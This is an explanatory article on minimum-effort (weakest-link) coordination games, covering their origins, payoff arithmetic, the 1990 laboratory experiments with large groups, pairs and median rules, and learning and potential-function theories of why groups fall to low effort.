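# Minimum-effort (weakest-link) coordination games: why groups settle on low effort and how language-model agents fare

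## How the game works and where it came from

In a minimum-effort game, also called a weakest-link game, each player pays for their own effort, and the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward. Economists use it to model joint work that is only as good as its worst-done part. Everyone would gain if all the players worked hard, and nobody gains by slacking while the others work. Even so, large groups in the laboratory usually end at or near the lowest effort available. Experimenters have been trying to explain this since around 1990, and in 2026 researchers also ran the game with language models as players.

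An airport ground crew is an everyday example. The plane cannot leave until the crew has finished the fuelling, baggage and cleaning, so the slowest job sets the departure time. If the fuelling runs late, a baggage handler gains nothing by hurrying. But a handler who holds up the plane also suffers, because the late departure counts against the whole crew.

The most quoted example comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer in 1983. As Brooks retells it in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the inhabitants of a low-lying island called Anarchia each build a stretch of dyke against the sea. The whole island floods once the water tops the lowest stretch, so everyone's protection equals the height of the lowest dyke. Hirshleifer was writing about public goods, which everyone in a community enjoys whoever provides them. Theorists had usually taken the supply of such a good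 to be the sum of people's contributions, but Hirshleifer used the minimum instead. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to one of the original diagrams, writes this as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution and X is the amount available to all. The diagram has two people, each of whom wants to match the other's contribution up to a personal maximum. Every matching pair of contributions below both maxima is therefore stable. Hirshleifer put the outcome at the highest matching pair, where the less willing person reaches their maximum.

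Brooks objects that the island is a poor example of the model because islanders can wall in their own land on every side, including the inland border. On a square island split down the middle between two people, a full ring takes three side-lengths of dyke instead of the two needed for the seafront, but it protects its owner even if the neighbour's dyke is low. Brooks thinks most of the standard examples have a similar flaw. A fast ship, for instance, can leave a convoy that sails at the speed of its slowest member. The game therefore describes a real situation only to the extent that people cannot escape the effects of others' low effort on their own. In an experiment, the rules prevent that escape.

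John Bryant reached the same formula in the same year from macroeconomics, in an article on unemployment theory, *A Simple Rational Expectations Keynes-type Model* (1983). Cooper and John (1988) restate the model in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*. Output per head equals the lowest effort that anyone supplies. Effort is unpleasant, and above a certain level, more of it would not be worth the extra consumption even if everyone joined in. Below that ceiling, each person does best to match the lowest effort among the others. Any common effort between zero and the ceiling can therefore persist, and people are better off the higher it is. The economy can get stuck at low output even though wages and prices are free to move and expectations are rational. Cooper and John call this a coordination failure. Everyone would gain if all raised their effort together, but no one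 has a reason to raise it alone. In a minimum-effort game, this failure is a low-effort trap, in which a group settles on low effort although all its members would earn more at high effort.

The two founding models use the same formula but predict different behavior. Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the best of the outcomes in which everyone's effort matches, while in Bryant's economy they can settle on any of them. This was hard to settle by theory alone, and van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested it in the laboratory in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Their large groups fell to the lowest effort level.

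### The payoffs

The players in that experiment chose their efforts at the same moment, without talking, and each of them earned

payoff = a × (group minimum) − b × (own effort) + c

The group minimum is the lowest effort anyone in the group chose that round. The number a is the reward for each unit of the group minimum, b is the cost of each unit of one's own effort, and c is a constant that keeps earnings from going negative. The reward a must exceed b, or players would gain nothing from effort even if everyone made it. The cost b must be above zero because players would risk nothing by choosing high effort if it were free.

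In the main version of the game, a was $0.20, b was $0.10 and c was $0.60, and players chose whole-number efforts from 1 to 7 (Crawford, 1991, *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*). The following table shows the resulting earnings per round, in dollars. The empty cells are impossible combinations, because the group minimum can never be higher than a player's own effort.

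| Own effort | Min. 1 | Min. 2 | Min. 3 | Min. 4 | Min. 5 | Min. 6 | Min. 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | | | | | | |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | | | | | |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | | | | |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | | | |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | | |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

Suppose everyone has chosen 4, so each player earns $1.00. A player who moves up to 5 pays ten cents more for effort but leaves the minimum at 4, and so earns $0.90. A player who moves down to 3 saves ten cents on effort but lowers the minimum to 3 and loses twenty cents of reward, and so also earns $0.90. Because no player can gain by changing only their own choice, game theorists call this set of choices a Nash equilibrium.

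The same argument holds for any common effort, not just 4. Each step up lowers a player's payoff by b, and each step down lowers it by a − b, and both amounts are positive. (At 7 a player can only step down, and at 1 only up, so there are fewer deviations to rule out.) Unequal efforts cannot form an equilibrium, because anyone above the minimum could drop to it and gain b per unit. If players do not choose at random, the game therefore has exactly seven equilibria, one for each effort level.

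In the equilibrium where everyone chooses effort k, each player earns (a − b) × k + c, which here is $0.60 plus $0.10 for every unit of k. Each player therefore earns $0.70 when everyone chooses 1, $0.80 when everyone chooses 2, and so on up to $1.30 at 7. All the players rank the seven equilibria in the same order, so they have nothing to bargain over. Everyone choosing 7 is the efficient equilibrium, also called the payoff-dominant one, and no player would prefer any other outcome in the table.

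High effort is risky, as the column for a minimum of 1 shows. A player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 earns $0.10, the worst result in the game. A player who chooses 1 earns $0.70 whatever the others do, because that choice fixes the minimum at 1. Effort 1 is therefore the safe choice. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, define playing safe as taking the action with the best worst case. In this game, the worst case improves by ten cents with every unit of effort a player gives up.

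A player who knows every number in the table still doesn't know what the others will choose. In Crawford's view, this strategic uncertainty undercuts the usual argument that rational players will play some particular equilibrium. The usual ways of sorting good equilibria from bad ones help little, because most of them check whether players would stick to an equilibrium they already expect, and all seven pass. Even if the efficient equilibrium is plainly the best, Crawford argues, a player who chooses 7 must think it likely that all the others find the case for 7 obvious and expect everyone else to find it obvious too. One member who doubts this, or who merely suspects that somebody else does, is enough to make 7 a bad choice. *Do we all coordinate in the long run?* (Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe, 2023) makes the same point about a four-player version, in which merely suspecting that one other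 player will provide low effort is a reason to do the same.

### How sure a player has to be

It is possible to put a number on this. Take a player who thinks that the others will either all choose 7 or include at least one person at 1, with nothing in between, and let P be the chance that all of them choose 7. Compared with the safe choice, effort 7 gains (a − b) × 6 if they do and loses b × 6 if they don't. The gamble pays on average when

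P × (a − b) > (1 − P) × b

which simplifies to P > b/a. The fraction b/a is the cost ratio, the cost of a unit of effort divided by the reward for a unit of group minimum. In the 1990 game it is one half. The table agrees: effort 7 stands to gain sixty cents over the safe choice ($1.30 against $0.70) or to lose sixty cents ($0.10 against $0.70), so it takes better than even odds.

Even odds sounds like a modest demand. But P is the chance that every one of the others chooses 7, and that chance shrinks quickly as the group grows. If each of the other n − 1 players independently chooses 7 with probability p, then P is p multiplied by itself n − 1 times, and the condition becomes

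p > (b/a)^(1/(n − 1))

The table below shows this calculation for a cost ratio of one half. Its last two columns assume a player who is 90 percent sure of each of the others, which is more confidence than most people have in a stranger.

| Players in the group | Confidence needed in each other player | Chance that all others choose 7 if each does so with probability 0.90 | Average earnings from choosing 7 in that case |
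|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | $1.18 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.66 | $0.89 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.39 | $0.56 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.23 | $0.37 |

The safe choice earns $0.70 in every row. The confident player should choose 7 with one or four others, but not with nine, even if their opinion of people stays the same. With fourteen others, choosing 7 earns, on average, barely half as much as the safe choice.

When effort costs less, a player needs less confidence in each of the others, but the effect is smaller in a big group. If the cost ratio falls from one half to one tenth, the confidence needed falls from 0.50 to 0.10 with a single partner, but only from 0.95 to 0.85 with fourteen others.

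Real players have five efforts between the top and the bottom to worry about as well. Cartwright (2018), in *The Optimal Strategy in the Minimum Effort Game*, extends the calculation to any set of beliefs. Raising one's effort by one unit, from k − 1 to k, always costs b. It brings in a only if all the others have chosen k or more, so the step pays when the chance of that exceeds b/a. Since the chance can only fall as k rises, a player should keep climbing until it drops to b/a or below. In Cartwright's final form, the best effort is the lowest k for which

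F(k) ≥ 1 − (b/a)^(1/(n − 1))

where F(k) is the probability, in the player's mind, that any one other player chooses k or less.

A newcomer with no idea what others will do might give each of the seven efforts a one-in-seven chance. At a cost ratio of one half, this newcomer should choose 4 with one partner, 3 in a group of three, 2 in a group of four or five, and 1 in any larger group, even though the newcomer thinks low efforts no more likely than high ones. In a group of fifteen, the right-hand side of Cartwright's condition is about 0.05, so a player who expects even one person in twenty to choose 1 does best to choose 1 too.

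Cartwright assumes that a player treats the others as alike and as choosing independently, which seems natural for strangers at separate screens in a laboratory but less so for people who have a great deal in common. If a player believes that the others all reason in the same way and so will all choose the same effort, the exponent disappears, the condition returns to P > b/a, and coordinating in a group of fifteen is no harder than in a pair. Much of the effect of group size therefore depends on how far players see one another as separate sources of risk. The result also applies only to a single round. In a repeated game, Cartwright notes, a player may have reason to choose more effort than the formula allows, at a loss, to signal a wish for higher effort.

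The same threshold appears when players can randomise. For any two effort levels, there is an equilibrium in which everybody picks the higher one with probability (b/a)^(1/(n − 1)) and the lower one otherwise. Cartwright proves that these mixtures and the common efforts are the only equilibria, which makes 28 in a game with seven efforts. Oddly, the equilibrium probability of high effort rises when effort costs more, because the others must be more likely to choose it before a player is indifferent between the two levels. A mixture's average payoff is no higher than if everyone chose its lower effort. Such equilibria seem implausible as a forecast of what people do, but they are useful for marking the tipping point, the level of confidence in the others above which high effort is worthwhile.

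### The stag hunt and the public goods game

The closest simple relative of the minimum-effort game is the stag hunt, which Crawford traces to a passage Jean-Jacques Rousseau published in 1755. Hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them do their part. Any of them can leave to catch rabbits, which takes no cooperation but yields less. In the formula, a stands for the expected value of the stag and b for the rabbits a hunter gives up to hunt it.

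Crawford strips the game down to two efforts, 1 and 2, with a reward of 2 per unit of group minimum and a cost of 1 per unit of effort. With two players the payoffs are:

| Own effort | Partner chooses 2 | Partner chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The stag hunt is thus a minimum-effort game with two players and two effort levels. It already has the features of the larger game, with two equilibria that both players rank the same way, a safe choice, and a threshold of one half, but it doesn't show the effect of group size. If players meet partners drawn at random from a large population, effort 2 has the higher average payoff when more than half of the population chooses it. If the whole population plays together as one group, one person choosing effort 1 cuts the payoff of effort 2 from 2 to 0 for everyone who chose it.

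This may be why some early writers were so hopeful. Brooks quotes a 1998 textbook by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer that gives a two-player example with the same payoffs, less one point in every cell, and suggests it is "sensible" for both players to contribute. That is reasonable for two people who think well of each other, but the arithmetic above gives little reason to extend it to a group of fifteen.

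The public goods game differs from the minimum-effort game more than it appears to. In its standard linear form, each unit a player gives costs that player more than it returns to them, but the group gains overall. A four-player version can keep the efforts from 1 to 7, the cost of ten cents a unit and the constant of sixty cents, but replace the minimum with a payment of five cents to each of the four for every unit anyone gives. When all four give the same amount, each earns the same as in the 1990 table, from $0.70 at 1 to $1.30 at 7.

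If one of four players at 7 drops to 1, that player's earnings fall from $1.30 to $0.70 in the minimum-effort game. In the public goods game they rise to $1.60, because the player saves sixty cents of effort and gives up only thirty cents of reward, while the other three fall to $1.00. Each unit a player gives costs them ten cents and brings back five, whatever the others do, so giving less always earns more, and everyone giving 1 is the only equilibrium. Even a player certain that the other three will give 7 has no reason to give more than 1.

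Free-riding means benefiting from what others contribute without contributing a share. The minimum rule prevents this, so in Brooks's retelling, an islander who builds no dyke floods along with the neighbours. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted from theory that free-riding would be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common where only the largest single contribution counts. That seems right, but effort may still be low, because people can also hold back when they are unsure what others will do.

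A group at the bottom therefore looks the same from outside in both games, with everyone giving the least they can, but the reasons differ. In the public goods game, members give the least because each would take advantage of any generosity from the others. In the minimum-effort game, every member at 1 would gladly choose 7 if they were certain the rest would too. Gudmundsson and Hougaard describe the barrier as free-riding in the public goods game and as a matter of trust in the weakest-link game, where trust is the belief that no other member will choose a lower effort.

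The difference between the weakest-link and public goods games affects what might help. Gudmundsson and Hougaard study players who can bind themselves in advance through smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out promises automatically. In the weakest-link game, they have each player promise to match the lowest investment among the others. Players would want to do this anyway once they knew what the others had chosen, so the promise requires no sacrifice. It is also safe, because nobody ends up investing more than the least willing member, and it allows the whole group to reach the highest investment level. In the public goods game, they have each player promise to match the average of the others' investments, rounded down. This promise needs enforcement, because a player who could break it after seeing the others' investments would always earn more by giving less.

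## The first experiments, 1989 to 1994

The first laboratory results gave some support to Hirshleifer's optimism. Harrison and Hirshleifer had pairs of people contribute to a shared good under three rules, which set the amount of the good by the sum of the two contributions, the smaller one or the larger one. The partners behaved much as theory predicted under all three rules when they chose in turn, but got only part of the way to the predicted outcome when they chose at the same time.

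Taking turns removes most of the difficulty from a two-player weakest-link game. With the 1990 payoffs, a second player who sees the first choose 7 earns $1.30 by matching it and less by choosing anything lower. The first player can therefore choose 7 with little risk, as long as the partner prefers more money to less. When partners choose at the same time, each has to guess what the other will do, but there is only one other person to predict.

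Larger groups did worse. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker ran games resembling the large-group version in 1989, and Crawford reports that their results were similar to those of van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in 1990. The 1990 experiment became the standard reference, and its variations rule out several simple explanations for low effort.

### Ten rounds in a large group

Van Huyck and colleagues had undergraduates at Texas A&M University play in groups of 14 to 16 that stayed together for ten rounds. The experimenters explained the game to everyone at the start and announced the group minimum after each round. Players could work out their own earnings from this, but not who had chosen what. In a few cases the experimenters announced everyone's effort instead, which seems to have made little difference.

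Players received their total earnings from all rounds. In a typical two-hour session, this could range from $5.74 to $35.30, so students had good reason to take their choices seriously.

Efforts varied widely in the first round, then fell quickly. By the tenth round, 72 percent of players were choosing 1, which was the most common choice in every session. Crawford (1998), in *Traditional, Evolutionary, and Adaptive Approaches to Equilibrium Selection*, counts nine trials with large groups and reports a very strong downward drift in all nine. In a group of fifteen, 72 percent is about eleven people, so about four were still choosing a higher effort. Their extra effort was wasted because others chose 1.

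The experimenters also recorded players' predictions about one another. Crawford thinks these predictions, together with the choices, support a simple account of how people learn in such games. In this account, players assume the others will keep choosing much as they have been, and they move toward the effort that would pay best if that were true.

### How a group falls

An invented group of fifteen players shows how this kind of learning leads to the lowest effort level. Their earnings follow the 1990 payoff table. After each round, everyone above the group minimum lowers their effort about halfway to it, with one exception in the second round.

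| Round | Chose 7 | Chose 6 | Chose 5 | Chose 4 | Chose 3 | Chose 2 | Chose 1 | Group minimum | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | $0.49 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | $0.49 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 1 | $0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 1 | $0.70 |

Most of the group starts high, with ten of the fifteen players choosing 5 or more. But one player chooses 2, so the minimum is 2. The four players who chose 7 earn $0.30 each, when they could have earned $0.80 by choosing 2.

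In round 2, nearly everyone lowers their effort. One player, who chose 4 in the first round, now suspects that somebody will go below 2 and so chooses 1, which lowers the minimum to 1. Nobody else goes below 2, so without this choice the minimum would have stayed at 2 and the group would have settled there. The mistake costs the player ten cents and each of the others twenty. The others now have a strong reason to choose 1 as well.

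The players who began at 7 earn $0.30, $0.40, $0.60 and then $0.70. Their earnings rise every time they lower their effort, so each cut looks like a good decision to them. The group has done badly only in comparison with the $1.30 each player could have earned. Real groups were slower and less orderly than this one, as the stragglers in the tenth round show.

Raising the minimum again is much harder. Crawford (1997) points out in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that one player's effort can affect the minimum only by lowering it. If one of the fifteen players goes back to 7 in round 5, the minimum stays at 1 and that player earns $0.10 instead of $0.70. If the experimenters announce only the minimum, the others never find out that anyone chose a higher effort. Even if fourteen of the fifteen go back to 7, the minimum is still 1 and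 all fourteen earn $0.10.

So one person can bring a group down from 7, but everyone has to raise their effort to bring it back up from 1. Mistakes, doubts and experiments therefore tend to push a large group downward, even if its members are as likely to try a higher effort as a lower one.

### Free effort, then costly effort again

To check whether the players were confused or did not care enough about the money to look for the best outcome, van Huyck and colleagues had most of their groups play a second game in which effort cost nothing. Everything else stayed the same, including the people, the group size and the minimum rule. Each player now earned $0.60 plus $0.20 for every unit of the group minimum, from $0.80 at a minimum of 1 to $2.00 at a minimum of 7. Choosing 7 could never pay less than choosing anything else, and it paid more whenever a lower choice would have pulled the minimum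 down.

Although their choices had just fallen toward 1, 84 percent of the same people chose 7 in the first free round, and 96 percent did by the fifth. Crawford concludes that they had understood their incentives all along, and that their effort had fallen earlier because of strategic uncertainty. That seems right. The free game removes the risk of high effort but keeps the arithmetic about as hard, so if confusion had caused the low efforts, it should have caused them here too.

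The experimenters then brought back the ten-cent cost. Although the players had just seen nearly everyone choose 7, efforts scattered again and fell even faster than the first time, and within five rounds 84 percent of players were at 1. In *When and Why?*, a survey of this kind of experiment, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) note that the result was essentially the same even after the free rounds had set an efficient precedent.

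Part of the reason may be that 96 percent was barely high enough. In a group of fifteen at these payoffs, a player needs to be about 95 percent sure that each of the others will choose 7 before 7 beats the safe choice. Someone who expected the others to behave exactly as they had in the fifth free round would only just have found 7 worthwhile. Players also had an obvious reason to expect fewer 7s, because a choice that had been free now cost seventy cents. Where everyone had reached 7, the precedent was stronger, but it came from a game without risk. It showed that the others would choose 7 when doing so was safe, which no one had much reason to doubt.

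### Pairs and threes

Some sessions ended with a fourth game, in which the experimenters restored the original payoffs and split the group into pairs. (One session had a group of three.) Players learned only their own pair's minimum. In one version they kept the same partner throughout, and in the other they met a different partner every round.

In fixed pairs, efforts varied a good deal at first, but within seven rounds 90 percent of players had reached the maximum effort of 7. These players had already seen effort collapse twice in a large group, so that experience had not permanently put them off high effort. They seem to have treated the pair as a different situation.

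A fixed pair has two advantages over a large group. Each player has only one other person to worry about, and either player can lead. A player who holds at 7 for a few rounds loses money, but as soon as the partner raises their effort, the pair's minimum rises and both earn more. In a group of fifteen, someone who raises their effort gains nothing unless all fourteen others are already above the old minimum. Crawford finds that players seemed to use their choices to influence others' later choices only in the fixed pairs. Elsewhere, they appeared to use past rounds only to predict the next one.

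Changing partners every round keeps the group small but removes the lasting partnership. A player who holds at 7 will probably not benefit from any encouragement this gives, because the player will have a different partner next round. Efforts showed no clear trend, neither climbing to 7 as in the fixed pairs nor sinking to 1 as in the large groups. There were only two trials, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that small size prevented the fall and that a lasting partnership produced the climb.

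The players' incentives can explain why effort did not trend downward. At a cost ratio of one half, raising effort by one step increases a player's expected earnings if more than half of the possible partners already choose at least the higher level. A player who could be paired with anyone in the room therefore does best to match the median effort, whereas in the large group the best choice was to match the lowest. One very cautious person in the room lowers the earnings of only one partner per round and hardly shifts the median.

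Knez and Camerer (1994), in *Creating Expectational Assets in the Laboratory*, studied group sizes between pairs and large groups. Groups of three reached the best equilibrium infrequently, so the success of fixed pairs does not reliably extend to groups with even one more person. When they merged two groups into a larger one, the result was always worse. The merger is a useful test because the players had already played the game but knew less about the newcomers, and the combined group's minimum depends on the members of both groups.

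Knez and Camerer call players' beliefs about the minimum an "expectational asset", or a liability if the beliefs are pessimistic. Under the 1990 payoffs, two groups with identical members and rules can differ by sixty cents per person per round only because one expects a minimum of 7 and the other expects 1. Both groups' expectations are correct, and nobody can earn more by changing only their own effort. A firm that merges two well-run teams may therefore lose valuable expectations even if every member is as able and willing as before.

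Later experimenters who used the 1990 payoffs in groups of 6 to 14 saw the same fall, according to Devetag and Ortmann, so it evidently does not require a group as large as fifteen.

### The median in place of the minimum

The large groups differ from the pairs in size, but they also give more people the power to ruin things for everyone else. To see how much the minimum rule itself matters, one can keep a large group and change the rule. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, did this with groups of nine, in which the median effort replaced the minimum. In the main version each player earned, in dollars,

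payoff = 0.10 × (group median) − 0.05 × (group median − own effort)² + 0.60

Players lose money for choosing an effort above or below the median. As before, everyone choosing the same effort is an equilibrium, whatever the level, and each level pays what it did in the minimum-effort game.

Crawford compares the minimum and median games to a faculty meeting that cannot start without a quorum. The members all want it to start on time, but none of them likes to wait, so each tries to arrive just as the quorum is reached. Under the minimum rule the quorum is the whole faculty, so if one member is habitually late, the others learn to come late too. Under the median rule half the faculty is enough, so the meeting can start without that member.

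In all twelve trials that Crawford counts, the median group stayed almost exactly at its first median. That first median varied from group to group and was usually below 7, so most groups still earned less than they could have. A minimum-effort group that began with the same spread of choices would have kept falling.

This is to be expected, because when all nine players choose the same effort, five of them must change in the same direction to move the median. A single player who chooses less or more has no effect on the others. The median rule therefore prevents one pessimistic player from pulling the group down, but it also makes it hard for a group that starts at a mediocre effort to improve.

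Group size seems to matter much less under this rule. In some sessions each player took part in two median games at once, one in a group of nine and one in a group of twenty-seven. The results did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary sessions.

Devetag and Ortmann warn that the median game is hard to compare with the 1990 minimum-effort game because the penalties also changed. In the minimum-effort game, every unit of effort above the minimum costs ten cents. In the median game, missing the median by one unit costs only five cents, but missing it by six costs $1.80. A player who chooses 7 when the median is 1 therefore loses $1.10, while a player who chooses 7 when the minimum is 1 still earns ten cents in the minimum-effort game. Devetag and Ortmann think these harsher penalties work against the median rule's greater tolerance of individual mistakes and may even cancel it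 out.

The objection is fair but probably does not overturn the result. Steep penalties for overshooting should make people more cautious, yet the median groups stayed at their first median. The penalties could also have helped keep them there, since straying far from the median in either direction sharply reduced earnings. But in one version of the 1991 experiment, missing the median by any amount cut a player's earnings for the round to zero, and those groups stayed at their first median too. The randomly matched pairs of 1990 also did best by matching a median, but they used the ordinary payoff table, so the penalties cannot explain why their choices did not drift downward.

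A follow-up experiment by the same three economists in 1993 showed that a group playing the median game could reach the highest effort level, 7, if it started with the right expectations. Each round, eighteen people bid for nine places in the game, and the experimenters announced the price before play began. In all eight trials, bidders soon pushed the price so high that they could recover it only if everyone chose 7, and then everyone did. No player can earn more than $1.20 when the median is 6, so anyone who pays more than that must be counting on a median of 7, and the other eight winners can infer this. An auction might not have the same effect on a large group under the minimum rule, since a single doubtful winner could lower the minimum for everyone.

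### What theory had predicted

Before these experiments, many economists would have assumed that players who all preferred the same equilibrium would reach it. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had built that assumption into their 1988 general theory of how players choose among equilibria, which gives first priority to an equilibrium that is better for everyone. Their theory predicts that players in the large-group game will choose 7. The obvious alternative was that cautious players would make the choice with the best worst case. The table compares both predictions with the results.

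| Game | Equilibrium best for all | Choice with the best worst case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rule, 14 to 16 players | 7 | 1 | Fell toward 1 |
| Minimum rule, fixed pairs | 7 | 1 | 90 percent reached 7 |
| Minimum rule, changing pairs | 7 | 1 | No clear trend |
| Median rule, 9 players | 7 | 3 | Stayed at the first median |

Neither prediction fits all the results. Players reached the best equilibrium in fixed pairs but not in large groups, although the payoff table was the same. Caution describes the large groups well, but not the fixed pairs or the median game. In the median game, the safest choice was 3, but groups settled wherever they had started.

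Crawford concludes from this that theory alone will not show which equilibrium people reach, and that economists have to measure how uncertain players are at the start and how they learn. He cites Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 compared purely theoretical work on coordination to trying to prove by logic that a joke must be funny.

Researchers still disagree about how often groups fail to coordinate outside these particular experiments. Devetag and Ortmann quote a 2003 textbook by Camerer that lists "Coordination failure is common" among the field's basic findings. But they expect failure to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because later experimenters often got better results by changing features such as the number of rounds or the reward for high effort.

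## Theories of why low effort wins, and their tests

Every common effort level is an equilibrium at any group size and at any cost below the reward. Equilibrium theory therefore doesn't explain why a group of fifteen would end at 1 rather than 7, why pairs would do better than large groups, or why people would choose lower effort when effort costs more. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, point out that simple theories of learning have the same problem. With a reward of twenty cents, a player who responds to last round's choices does best to match the lowest of them whether a unit of effort costs one cent or nineteen.

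Experimenters keep finding regular patterns in these games that the equilibrium argument does not explain. Goeree and Holt think these patterns can guide a better theory, while some other theorists have concluded that anything can happen in such games, so experiments on them are useless for theory. Most attempts at a better theory add differences between players, mistakes, or both.

### Scattered choices and a falling minimum

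Crawford (1995), in *Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games*, starts from the fact that players hold different beliefs, so their first choices vary. After each round, each player moves some or all of the way from their own last effort toward the last group minimum. Each player also deviates somewhat from this adjustment, up or down, because people draw different conclusions from the same history. These deviations shrink as the players see more rounds together, and eventually the group settles.

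Small deviations explain why effort can fall below the first round's minimum. If everyone moved toward that minimum without deviating, the group would settle there. But when fifteen people aim for the same effort level and each misses by a little, someone will probably land below it, and everyone then aims for that lower level.

A stripped-down version of the model shows how much group size matters. Suppose that first choices average 5, with a standard deviation of 1.5. From then on everyone aims at the last group result but misses by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in round 2, half that in round 3, and so on. If choices and misses follow a bell curve, and efforts can take any value down to 1, the expected results are:

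| Group and rule | First-round result | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 players, minimum | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 3 players, minimum | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 15 players, minimum | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 9 players, median | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The players are equally cautious in every row. The large group falls almost to the lowest effort level only because the lowest of fifteen choices tends to be much further below the average than the lowest of two. Under the median rule, high and low deviations cancel out, so the group stays roughly where it began, as groups did in the 1991 median-rule experiments.

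This explains the drift well, but it can't make exact predictions without estimates of the size of the deviations and the speed of adjustment. Crawford estimated both from the same experiments the model was meant to explain. The simple version above also leaves out the cost of effort, and it predicts that effort in pairs will fall slightly, whereas the fixed pairs in the 1990 experiments rose to 7.

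### Earning more than the others

In an earlier paper, Crawford borrowed the idea of evolutionary stability from the biologist John Maynard Smith. A common way of behaving is evolutionarily stable if a rare deviator does worse than those who keep to it. The deviator can earn more than the others even while earning less than before, and in that case the behavior is not stable.

If players copy whoever earns the most, one player's drop in effort can spread to the whole group. When fifteen players in the 1990 game all choose 4, each earns $1.00. If one of them drops to 3, that player earns $0.90 and the other fourteen earn $0.80, so the others copy the drop. The same thing can happen again at 3 and at 2, so only effort 1 is stable. In the median game, a player who drops alone earns less but doesn't reduce anyone else's earnings. In pairs that change every round, the drop reduces only one partner's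 earnings at a time, so most of the other players still earn more than the player who dropped. Any common effort can therefore last in both cases, which fits what the experimenters saw.

A player who lowers effort by one unit earns more than the others by exactly the cost of that unit, so even a cost of one cent puts that player ahead. As Goeree and Holt note, theories of imitation do not predict that changing the cost will matter.

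*Evolution and Long Run Equilibria in Coordination Games* (1997) applies a different evolutionary model to games that a whole population plays at once. Players usually choose their best reply but occasionally make mistakes, and in the long run the population spends nearly all its time in the equilibria that are easiest to reach by mistake and hardest to leave. One mistake can lower the minimum, but raising it takes a simultaneous mistake by everyone, so the model predicts the lowest effort in any group of two or more, whatever the cost of effort. That prediction is too strong, which suggests that a theory should also account for how much payoff a player loses by each mistake.

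### The potential function

The potential function does this. It is a single number for the whole group that changes, whenever one player changes effort, by exactly as much as that player's own payoff. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley worked out the general theory of such functions in 1996. For the minimum-effort game the function is

V = a × (group minimum) − b × (sum of all efforts)

If one player raises their effort by one without raising the minimum, both that player's payoff and V fall by b. If one player lowers the minimum by one, both change by b − a. V differs from the group's total earnings because it counts the reward once, while each of the n players receives it.

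When everyone chooses the same effort e, the sum of efforts is n × e and the function becomes

V = (a − nb) × e

V is highest when everyone chooses the highest effort if n is smaller than a/b, and when everyone chooses the lowest effort if n is larger. In the 1990 game a was twenty cents and b was ten, so a/b was 2.

| Players | a − nb | V if all choose 1 | V if all choose 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
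| 3 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 | −$0.70 |
| 15 | −$1.30 | −$1.30 | −$9.10 |

A group of two is exactly on the dividing line, and a group of three already favours low effort. At the same reward, a group of fifteen would favour high effort only if a unit of effort cost less than one and a third cents.

V can predict behaviour even though no player is trying to maximise it. Suppose a group moves between two neighbouring efforts, one player at a time. When the group moves from 4 to 5, each player except the last loses ten cents by going up, and only the last one gains. In a group of fifteen, that is fourteen losing moves, for a total loss of $1.40. When the group moves from 5 to 4, the first player to go down loses ten cents, and everyone else then gains by following. If people sometimes make losing moves, but less often when they would lose more, a large group will move down much more easily than up.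 In a pair, each direction takes one losing move of ten cents.

With two players and two efforts, the function picks the same outcome as Harsanyi and Selten's older idea of risk dominance, which compares what a player would lose by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. *Coordinating with Incomplete Information* (Li, 2023) gives an example with efforts of 10 and 20, a reward of 1 per unit and a cost of 0.8. A player who leaves the high equilibrium loses 2, and a player who leaves the low one loses 8. Multiplying the two players' losses gives 4 for the high equilibrium and 64 for the low one, and the low one is risk-dominant because its product is larger. Harsanyi and Selten had told players to ignore risk dominance when another equilibrium was better for everyone, but in 1995 Harsanyi came to prefer it, at least for some games.

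The dividing line helps explain several earlier results. Goeree and Holt observe that nb/a was about 7 in the large groups of 1990 and zero when effort was free, which may be why behavior differed so much between the two. It was exactly 1 in the pairs, and the pairs that changed every round showed no trend. The dividing line also suggests another reason for Knez and Camerer's poor results in groups of three. They thought a third player made coordination harder because everyone then had to consider what the others believed about each other. On the potential account, groups of three did poorly only because effort cost half the reward. The account predicts that effort would rise in groups of three if its cost were low enough, and fall in pairs if its cost were high enough.

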